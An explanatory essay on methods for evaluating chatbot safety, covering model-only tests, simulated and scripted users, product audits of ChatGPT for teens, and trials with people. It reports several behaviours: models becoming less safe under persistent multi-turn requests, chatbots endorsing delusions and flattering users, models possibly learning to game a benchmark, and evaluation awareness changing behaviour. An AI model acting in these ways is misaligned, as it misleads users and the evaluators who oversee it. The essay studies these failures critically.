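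As expected, people with DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than people with DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got only 51 per cent of the improvement. The rest came from people writing different prompts for the better model. Another group used DALL-E 3 with an automatic step that rewrote their prompts, and this erased 58 per cent of the improvement. This shows how much a part of the product outside the model can affect the results.

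The participants were paid volunteers copying pictures, with a bonus for the best copies, so they had good reason to adapt. People asking for advice may adapt more or less. Their adaptation could also make conversations either safer or more harmful. If Martin's chatbot had asked for his sister's side of the story in the first week, he might never have written the angry messages he sent in the sixth. With a warmer chatbot, he might have written them by the third week, and more people might have written similar ones. A tester who reuses messages written to an old model will miss both possibilities.

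This could undo an improvement entirely. In the first calculation, the new model halved the failure rate on hard prompts. If it also led people to have twice as many hard conversations, users would still encounter 20,000 failures a day in those conversations.

### What tests of the model are good for

Tests of the model are still useful. They cost little, and a developer can run the same prompts on two versions in an afternoon and compare the results directly. Studies with people take longer, and the developer may have replaced the version being studied before they finish.

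Such tests are also enough when the content itself is the problem, because evaluators don't need to know how the reader felt about it. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that once an evaluator has classified a reply as illegal, for example, the task is complete.

Tests of the model are indispensable for severe misuse, because a developer can't wait to learn from usage records how many people have built a biological weapon. How common a prompt is in ordinary use also matters much less here, because an attacker will keep looking for one that works. A test made up entirely of hard prompts is a sensible way to prepare for such attackers.

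Even harm from misuse depends on more than the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring "harmful capability uplift", which concerns what a malicious person can accomplish with the model's help. A model might give alarming facts that are useless to a beginner, or harmless-looking advice that gets someone past the step where they were stuck. The paper accepts that fixed test sets are strong statistical measures but argues that they offer limited insight into the real world.

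The best reply to the critics is that a test of the model alone can stand in for measuring an effect on people, provided that someone has first shown that its results correlate with that effect. Ibrahim and colleagues accept this and give AnthroBench as an example. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnthroBench to test how human-like a chatbot's behaviour is.

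AnthroBench covers 14 behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or building a relationship with the user. One language model plays the user in 960 conversations of five turns each, and three others label the tested model's replies. To check whether the scores matched people's impressions, the researchers asked 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. People who used the first version rated how human-like it was at 4.0 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the second. They also tended to describe it in more human terms in writing afterwards.

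So the automated score does track something that happens in people's minds, which can't be said of most tests of the model. But the experiment compared two extremes, so it does not show that a small difference in score between two ordinary models would affect anyone. It also measured people's impressions after one short conversation. Seeing a chatbot as human-like might lead someone to depend on it too much, or it might just make the chatbot more pleasant to use. To turn AnthroBench into a test for harm, researchers would need to show that the impression leads to worse outcomes, probably by following people for much longer.

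This kind of stand-in can also stop working. The people in the experiment used a 2024 model, and newer models may create the same impression through behaviours that are not among the 14. This is more likely if a developer trains a model to score well on the test, since the model may learn to avoid the listed phrases while affecting users just as much. Developers who rely on the test would have to repeat the experiment with people from time to time, especially after a large change to the model.

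## Tests with scripted and simulated users

Testers can cover much of what single-prompt tests leave out without recruiting users. For example, another language model or a researcher posing as a teenager can play the user, or the tester can reuse messages that a real person once sent to a different chatbot. These tests can cover a user's circumstances, a conversation of a hundred messages, or a finished product with its memory and alerts. They are easy to repeat, and nobody gets hurt if the chatbot answers badly.

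### Telling the grader who is asking

*Safe for Whom?*, a December 2025 study by researchers at Saarland and Durham universities, measured how much a safety score changes when the grader knows the user's situation. The researchers used a language model to turn Reddit posts into 48 questions about health and money that anyone might ask, then put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in healthcare and finance invented clients to go with the questions, and the researchers kept 72 of these clients. A third had few vulnerabilities, a third had some, and a third had several, such as debt, poor health and isolation.

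OpenAI's model o3 graded the replies on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It graded each reply once for a generic user and again for each of the nine clients whose profiles matched the question's topic. For a generic user, the three models' average scores ranged from 4.6 to 5.1, which counts as safe. For the most vulnerable clients, the same replies averaged between 2.8 and 3.2, or "somewhat unsafe". For the least vulnerable clients, who had money, health and friends, they averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, so the generic scores were slightly too low for this group.

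One of the questions was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The reply recommended eating a bit less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. For a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia, these habits could trigger a relapse. The reply advised people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end.

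That example is convincing, but the grading instructions probably exaggerate the size of the gap. When o3 knew the client, it considered the client's situation at every step, and its instructions then allowed it to take off a point for high vulnerability or add one for low vulnerability. The instructions for the generic user had no such rule. This difference could account for up to half of the two-point drop. The researchers also did not check o3's scores against those of human experts, and some look harsh. In one case, a gig worker with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. The reply tells him to put the money in a savings account while he thinks, then to pay off expensive debt before investing. It scored no higher than 3. The researchers call the first step financially damaging, but a month's delay would cost him about $50. Their other complaint, that the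 reply's financial jargon might overwhelm him, seems fairer.

In practice, people often mention their circumstances, which might solve the problem. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They chose the facts by asking professionals which ones mattered most for safe advice and, separately, by asking regular chatbot users which ones they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same. With five facts in the question, the gap for the most vulnerable clients fell from about 1.8 points to 0.8 for finance and from about 2.2 to 1.4 for health.

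The researchers conclude that disclosure is not enough and that graders need to see full profiles. However, the remaining gap is close to the single point that the instructions allowed o3 to deduct. Rerunning the grading without that rule would show whether any real gap remains. The first experiment provides stronger evidence because its two-point drop is larger than the rule can explain. It suggests that a test that doesn't consider who the user is can overestimate the safety of advice for the people a mistake would harm most.

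### Longer conversations

Each of those clients asked a single question. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) examined what happens when a user keeps asking after the model refuses. They tested three models that anyone can download, each with two harmful requests. A second copy of the same model played the user and kept pursuing the request, whatever the first copy replied. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

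In a short version of the experiment, each side wrote two alternative messages at every turn, and the researchers followed every branch up to the model's sixth reply. They did this ten times for each model and request. The number of branches doubles with each message, so they could not follow every branch for longer. For the long version, they generated 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request, 15,000 in all, and continued each to the model's 51st reply. The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe.

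| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | A | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | B | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | A | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | B | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | A | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | B | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Most of the decline came early. On request A, Gemma's score fell by 47 points over the first six replies and by another 23 over the next 45. A tester who checked only the first reply would have seen almost nothing wrong. Checking six would have revealed the decline but missed the lowest scores.

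Salmani and Lewis ran the simulated user's messages through the same classifier to check whether the user had simply become better at attacking. After the first 15 to 20 exchanges, the classifier usually rated at least half of these messages safe, while the model's replies continued to get worse. This suggests that the earlier conversation affected the replies, perhaps because a model that has complied once is more likely to comply again. The evidence is not conclusive, because a harmless-looking follow-up question can still be part of a harmful request. The researchers also relied on one classifier and did not check its labels against human judgments.

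The scores are weak evidence of how ChatGPT or any other large commercial product would do. The three models are fairly small, and Salmani and Lewis ran them without the filters and monitoring that a company would add. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell from two requests how common the decline is.

OpenAI had already reported a similar weakness in ChatGPT's conversations with people in distress, rather than with attackers. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened.

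In May 2026 OpenAI announced a partial remedy in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. It had retrained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation. It had also introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes the notes so that ChatGPT can take them into account in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

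OpenAI tested these changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. It reported that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the gains were 39 and 52 per cent respectively.

None of these percentages shows how often the model still fails. If 40 per cent of replies were safe before the update, a 50 per cent improvement raises the share to 60 per cent, and four replies in ten are still unsafe. If 64 per cent were safe, the same improvement raises the share to 96 per cent. On this reading, at most two-thirds of replies were safe before the update, because the share afterwards cannot exceed 100 per cent. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, at most half were safe before. If it meant that failures had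 halved, any share of replies could have been safe before the update.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports an earlier, absolute figure from OpenAI, which described an updated version of GPT-5 as more than 95 per cent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. A score of 95 per cent cannot rise by half, so the two claims must rest on different tests, different ways of counting or different models. The May 2026 tests were probably much harder. In that case the gains may be real and valuable, but nobody can add them to the earlier figure to work out how safe the product is now.

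OpenAI also evaluated the summaries more than 4,000 times. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary matters more than one in an ordinary reply, because ChatGPT may carry it into a later conversation, where the user has no reason to expect it. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

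### Histories from real conversations

Researchers can make a long test more realistic by starting from messages that people actually sent. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o.

The researchers looked for 16 chatbot behaviours. Fourteen are undesirable, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest or encouraging violence. The other two are discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence. A program cut the transcripts into stretches of up to 20 messages and picked out those in which the chatbot showed one of the behaviours especially often. Eight team members then checked these by hand and removed identifying details, which left 589 conversation histories.

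The researchers test a new model by giving it the conversation up to one of the user's messages and asking it to write the next reply. Before moving on to the user's next message, they replace the new model's reply with the original chatbot's. Each test therefore covers a single reply in a conversation the user had with another chatbot. GPT-5.1 graded the replies. In earlier checks, its labels had matched the majority view of human raters about four times in five.

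The table gives results for six of the 16 models Moore and colleagues tested, as percentages of replies. Lower figures are better in the first two columns, and higher figures are better in the third.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Shows romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
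| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 5.7 |

The original chatbots are a misleading baseline because the researchers selected stretches in which the chatbot had behaved badly. Almost any model would do better on them, including the same model on a second try. GPT-4o endorsed a delusion in only 36.7 per cent of its new replies. The test also leaves out the system prompt and memory that shaped the original conversations, which may explain part of the difference. If so, the test makes models look safer than they would be in a real product.

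Compared with GPT-4o's second attempt, which is the fairer comparison for a newer model, GPT-5.4 was far less likely to endorse a delusion, at 1.2 per cent, and more than twice as likely to discourage self-harm. But progress was not steady, as the older GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions about half as often as GPT-4o. Larger models did not reliably do better, and giving a model more time to reason made little difference. In one case, a user believed Qwen3.5-397B was sentient, and the model's reasoning before its reply included the conclusion that it could still be "alive" within the story.

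The smallest Qwen model shows why a single safety score would be a poor summary. It rarely endorsed a delusion or flirted, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7 per cent of the replies where that was called for. A developer who looked only at the undesirable behaviours would have ranked it among the best.

Moore and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation. With 350 additional messages, the share of replies in which it failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. After the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already shown each behaviour, another 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and relationship-building by about six, but had no clear effect on sycophancy or on encouraging harm. Nobody in these transcripts was trying to break the model's defences, so the result supports OpenAI's admission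 better than the adversarial experiment does. It also concerns a much more capable model than the three that Salmani and Lewis tested. However, the self-harm histories came from only six people.

The test's realism is also limited in other ways. A safer model might have steered these users in another direction weeks earlier and never received the messages in the test. A model might also have detected from the edited transcripts that it was being tested (known as evaluation awareness), which can change its behaviour. For example, the software that removed real names sometimes replaced them with full names and professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat.

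### Auditing the live product

The researchers ran all these tests on models without the rest of the product. An outside auditor can test the whole product by opening an account and posing as a user. The largest recent audit of this kind is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. It examined protections that OpenAI introduced on 18 August 2026 for users it knew or suspected to be between 13 and 17.

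Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, mostly from accounts registered to teenagers. Child psychiatrists and other specialists helped judge the replies. Some protections worked well. ChatGPT consistently refused sexual roleplay, for example, and the clinical reviewers thought much of its advice on mental health was sound.

OpenAI can alert parents who have linked their account to their child's if its systems detect a high-risk situation. The testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each one to a parent's. They played four invented teenagers with suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations that lasted from less than five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included explicit disclosures, and none led to an alert.

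Two accounts that the testers had used for weeks each produced two alerts. On the account from before the launch, the alerts arrived three hours and three days after the first message that called for crisis support. On the account from after the launch, both arrived within an hour of testing on the topic. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of troubling conversations than on the severity of what a teenager writes. A teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework and then disclosed a crisis might be no better protected than one with a new account.

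OpenAI, which reviewed a draft, replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The institute found that it had linked some test accounts for less time than that and others for more. It stood by its interpretation, but the difference in link times weakens it. The older accounts had both a long history and a long-standing link, so either could explain why they produced alerts. A tester could separate the two explanations by linking a new account, waiting a day and then running the same conversations.

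The audit still found a problem that no test of the model could have. A parent who linked an account during a family crisis might reasonably have expected the link to work at once, and OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after the institute's test.

The testers also registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote as young teenagers in more than 160 chats over seven days. ChatGPT's replies mentioned that the user was 13, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version. Reminders to take a break appeared in two chats of more than 150 messages each, but not during three-hour sessions in which testers sent nearly 400 prompts across several chats.

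The comparison of replies before and after the launch is harder to interpret. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent. For depression it fell from 63 to 3 per cent, while for substance use it rose from 4 to 58 per cent. The share that gave any resource fell only from 77 to 74 per cent, or about six replies. The share that encouraged the teenager to speak to a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 per cent. Almost all the replies before the launch contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe, but only 13 per cent did afterwards.

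The teenage mode may not have caused these changes. The institute acknowledges that any change in the underlying model between the two rounds would have affected the results, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's everyday models in August. The drop in hotline referrals affects a teenager in trouble the same way whatever caused it, but OpenAI would need to know the cause to decide whether to correct the model or the settings.

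Common Sense Media also campaigns on the issue. It rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to stop marketing the teenage version and keep teenagers off the product until it was safe. This campaigning may affect which results it emphasises, although it also published results that favour OpenAI. The testers wrote the test conversations to find out whether protections would fail, and that choice affects every percentage.

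The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*), has also tested ChatGPT by posing as teenagers. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that in the group's August 2025 test, the chatbot typically warned against a risky activity and then gave detailed, personalised plans for it. When the researchers repeated their requests on a larger scale, they classified more than half of 1,200 replies as dangerous. Imran Ahmed, who leads the group, called the guardrails "completely ineffective". OpenAI replied that it was still working to refine the chatbot.

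The replies showed that a user posing as a vulnerable teenager could get dangerous advice without much difficulty. They did not justify Ahmed's conclusion, because his own group counted a large share of them as not dangerous. The figure is also out of date, since OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's models several times since then and the Common Sense Media audit a year later found both sound advice and missing safeguards.

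Another report by the group, in October 2025, criticized the system through which users report problems to OpenAI. Weaknesses in that system could make dangerous replies harder to discover.

### How far the results reach

Simulated users are most useful for testing whether something can happen at all. If a company promises that its product will move children to a safer version, one account that stays in the adult version after the user gives an age of 13 shows that the promise can fail. This holds even if the tester was an adult looking for failures, as long as a child could have done the same.

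These tests can also show what makes a failure more likely, if the tester changes one thing at a time. Moore and colleagues kept the user's last message the same and added earlier messages, so they could attribute the change in GPT-5.4's replies to the longer history. In the audit of ChatGPT for Teens, both the model and the settings may have changed between the two rounds, so it is unclear what caused the difference in results.

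Even a very large simulation cannot show how often real users encounter the failures it finds. Salmani and Lewis generated 15,000 long conversations, which give a precise result for three models facing one kind of attacker but do not show how many people behave like that attacker. Tests with realistic histories have the same limitation. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41 per cent of replies when it had the longer history, but Moore and colleagues could not tell how many users reach that point, because they selected their histories for bad behaviour and took them from people who had come to harm.

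A simulation can even mislead developers about whether a new model behaves better or worse than the previous one. This may have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse than its predecessor with simulated users who raised self-harm but no worse in OpenAI's live trial.

Finally, tests with simulated users cannot show how a chatbot affects people outside the conversation. The auditors of ChatGPT for Teens could count how many replies named a hotline, but they had invented the teenagers, so they could not measure whether teenagers would call one. The chatbot also offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD that did not call for them. The auditors worry that teenagers who see too many referrals will stop reading them. They may well be right, but confirming it would require real teenagers.

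## Experiments with human participants

Researchers study how people respond to chatbots by recruiting volunteers, assigning them at random to different chatbots or to none, and comparing what they believe or do afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the chatbot. If one group ends up worse off by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause.

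### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, read descriptions of patients and answered as if the symptoms were their own. The ten cases ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. For each case, participants picked one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed beforehand on the right level of care. Four others had listed the relevant conditions, and a participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one of them.

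Three groups consulted a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two cases, and each group produced 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the models the full text of each case, with no participant involved. The table shows how often the models were right, as a percentage.

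| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full case | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

People who used the chatbots did much worse than the models had done alone. In each chatbot group, fewer than 34.5 per cent of answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2 per cent gave the right level of care. People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users' answers named a relevant condition, about 47 per cent of the other group's answers would have done so.

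Choosing the right level of care matters more to a patient than naming the illness, and the chatbots made no measurable difference to that choice. So the trial is better evidence that these chatbots failed to help than that they did harm. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

Some participants did not give the model all the relevant information. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when they had the full text, but in only 69 per cent of conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 participants had left important details out of their first message. A doctor would have asked for those details, but only seven of the 16 mentioned further symptoms later.

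Even more information was lost between the conversations and the participants' answers. A relevant condition appeared in 69 per cent of conversations but in only about a third of answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39 per cent were right, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The models could also be inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of the haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told that they needed emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

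To see whether a test without human participants could have predicted this, the researchers gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. Their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users' answers were right.

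Simulated patients did not predict the results well either. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations with the three models and named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the human participants did. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. When GPT-4o was the model giving advice, human users scored only about 3 points higher on the level of care for every 10 points higher that simulated patients scored. Scores for naming conditions showed no relationship between the two groups, although ten cases per model are too few to rule out a modest one.

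A simulated patient instructed to forget symptoms and ask leading questions might come closer to the results with people, but a developer would have to run the experiment with people to find out. Developers also can't assume that simulated users always err in the same direction. The simulated patients in this study made the chatbots look better than they were, while OpenAI's simulated users made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse on self-harm than its live trial did.

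### Advice that takes the user's side

Nobody can list the correct answers for a family quarrel like Martin's. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead measured how a chatbot's reply changed people's view of their own conduct.

In a first comparison, 11 models approved of what the user had done, or planned to do, 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. When Reddit users had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

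The experiments tested how such approval affects people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves as the writer of one of four such posts, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the writer had done. In a third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to take the participant's side and another not to, and they checked that the first version approved of users about as often as commercial products did.

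Approval made participants more convinced that they were in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and by 1.04 points in the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

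Yet participants preferred the flattering replies, rating their quality 9 to 15 per cent higher and saying they were more likely to come back for similar advice. This is experimental support for the explanation OpenAI could offer only in hindsight for the GPT-4o update, that users preferred a version that was worse for them. Labelling a reply as written by an AI lowered participants' trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. Making the reply warmer or more machine-like did not change that effect either.

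Cheng and colleagues call these effects harmful. This is easier to accept for the Reddit quarrels, where other people had judged the writers of the posts to be at fault, than for the quarrels in the live experiment. Some participants in that experiment may well have been in the right, and a chatbot that persuaded them to apologise would not have helped them.

The original experiments also compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. A later experiment with 1,099 people, reported by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. One conversation with a flattering chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more,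 or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. Both results can be true, because blaming someone and considering their perspective are different from feeling in the right. Still, they suggest that removing flattery may do less good than the original experiments imply, and that people may need a chatbot that actively challenges them.

### Use over days and weeks

A test that covers one conversation can miss effects that develop over weeks of advice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, published alongside a separate analysis of ChatGPT conversation logs. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive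 voice, and to discuss whatever they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as the history of technology. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that was compulsive or harmed other parts of the person's life.

The clearest randomised result is that people talked for longer when using voice than when using text. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, those with the neutral voice 5.56, and those with text 4.35. Letting people choose the topic also made conversations longer.

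The first version of the paper, from March 2025, also reports that voice users ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence. These findings are weaker than they look because the researchers adjusted for how long each person talked, and the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. Suppose the expressive voice had no effect on loneliness but led lonely people to chat for longer. Among people who talked for five minutes, the voice users would then be less lonely than the text users, so the voice would appear to reduce loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups without this adjustment would avoid the problem.

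The study's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how long to talk, from about one minute a day to nearly 28, so this comparison was not randomised. The researchers controlled for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone who went through a breakup in the second week might both grow lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. Fang and colleagues say they cannot establish the cause.

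Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole study, as did time spent with other people. The study had no comparison group that used no chatbot, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT contributed to either change. The season might explain both. Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes a day, so the study mainly tested light use.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a trial to isolate the effects of flattery by chatbots. They divided 1,364 American participants into four groups. For three weeks in early 2026, three of the groups discussed personal problems with a chatbot, which was flattering for one group, neutral for another and challenging for the third. These participants had 12 sessions of at least seven turns each. The fourth group used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done something unwise or was considering it, such as ending a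 friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery could do harm in those cases.

By the end, people who used the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than for people who used the neutral chatbot, on a seven-point scale. Users of the flattering chatbot were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 points compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who used the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

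In the same trial, flattery had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt others understood them, or how ready they were to admit they might be wrong. General mood did not differ between the chatbots either. The drop in satisfaction needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because satisfaction was an exploratory measure, chosen in advance but not a main outcome. The drop is also a difference between two chatbots, so it does not show whether people who used the neutral one were better or worse off than they would have been without a chatbot.

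Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind expected personalisation to make a chatbot more engaging. In *Tailored to you*, they had 992 people seek advice about their relationships from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version had access to the earlier sessions, another had a profile of the user drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

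Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day, whichever version they used. Closeness rose by about 0.6 points over the five days, and memory made no significant difference to the rise. The average gap between the memory and no-memory groups was 0.03 points, with a margin of error that runs from about −0.23 to 0.28. Memory might therefore still add to closeness, but probably less than half as much as repeated use did. Personalisation also did not make people regret sharing information or accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

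Memory did seem to affect what people told the chatbot. The number of personal details in their messages rose faster when the chatbot had memory, even though they did not report confiding more. This result was exploratory, but it is a good reason to look at transcripts as well as questionnaires.

People whose chatbot either had no information about them or remembered earlier sessions were also less comfortable asking other people for advice at the end of the week than at the start. Those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile remained comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a profile seems more like a machine and so is less likely to replace a friend, but this is a guess. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so part of the drop may come from answering the same questions twice.

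They also summarise an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a chatbot's memory of past chats had no effect on people's social and emotional health but led them to see the chatbot more as a friend than as a tool. So a design choice can change how people think about a chatbot without changing how they feel in general, at least over the periods researchers have tested.

Some chatbots benefit their users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app intended to support well-being before problems arise. The researchers asked participants to use the app at least twice a week, and on average participants used it on 3.5 days a week. After six weeks, the group assigned to the app reported more positive feelings than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but it fell faster in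 the app group. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, even those who hardly opened it, which guards against results that reflect only the people who liked it.

The gain in positive feelings in the Flourish trial was somewhat larger than the loss of social satisfaction in the flattery trial, but the two results don't conflict. Flourish's makers designed it to improve well-being, and the trial tested the whole app. Readers should not use its result to defend a general chatbot that tells people what they want to hear, or the flattery trial to criticize Flourish.

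### Role-play, old models and slow effects

People who act out a scenario have nothing at stake, which is a serious problem for the medical trial, whose participants read about symptoms they did not have. Real patients might do better because they know how they feel and can answer follow-up questions, but they might also do worse because they may be frightened or in pain. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid endangering anyone, and clinical reports of actual patients can supply some of the missing evidence.

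For advice about relationships, later work largely answers the objection that experiments rely on invented scenarios. The live experiment by Cheng and colleagues and both trials that followed it used people's own conflicts, problems or relationships. But in the real conflicts, the effect on feeling in the right was about half as large as in the first experiment with imagined ones, and the effect on willingness to make amends was about a third as large. One reason may be that people already have firm opinions about quarrels they have lived through. Estimates of harm based only on invented scenarios are probably too high.

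Most of these studies also relied on what people said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. There is some evidence that people do follow through. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, whose participants talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Taking the advice did not improve their well-being.

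Developers have since replaced all the models in the medical trial, which ran in the autumn of 2024. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer answers, and they would very likely score higher on exams. But Bean and colleagues found little connection between exam scores and patients' decisions, and they are unsure whether better scores would lead to better decisions. Higher scores alone are therefore no reason to assume that the problem has gone away. Running the same cases with a current model and new participants would settle the question. This would take weeks rather than years, since the original trial collected its data in less than two months.

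The age of the model matters less in the experiments on flattery, because Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to know what flattery does to people whatever model produces it. They used a GPT-4o version from November 2024 and controlled its behaviour with instructions. OpenAI's own measurements suggest that current products flatter people less than GPT-4o did, and if so, the total effect should be smaller too. Demand for flattery remains, however. When the researchers let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to.

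Trials that last weeks may still be too short. In the flattery trial, people shifted early towards asking the chatbot for advice. This shift persisted with no sign of increasing, but their sense that the chatbot understood them kept growing. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years.

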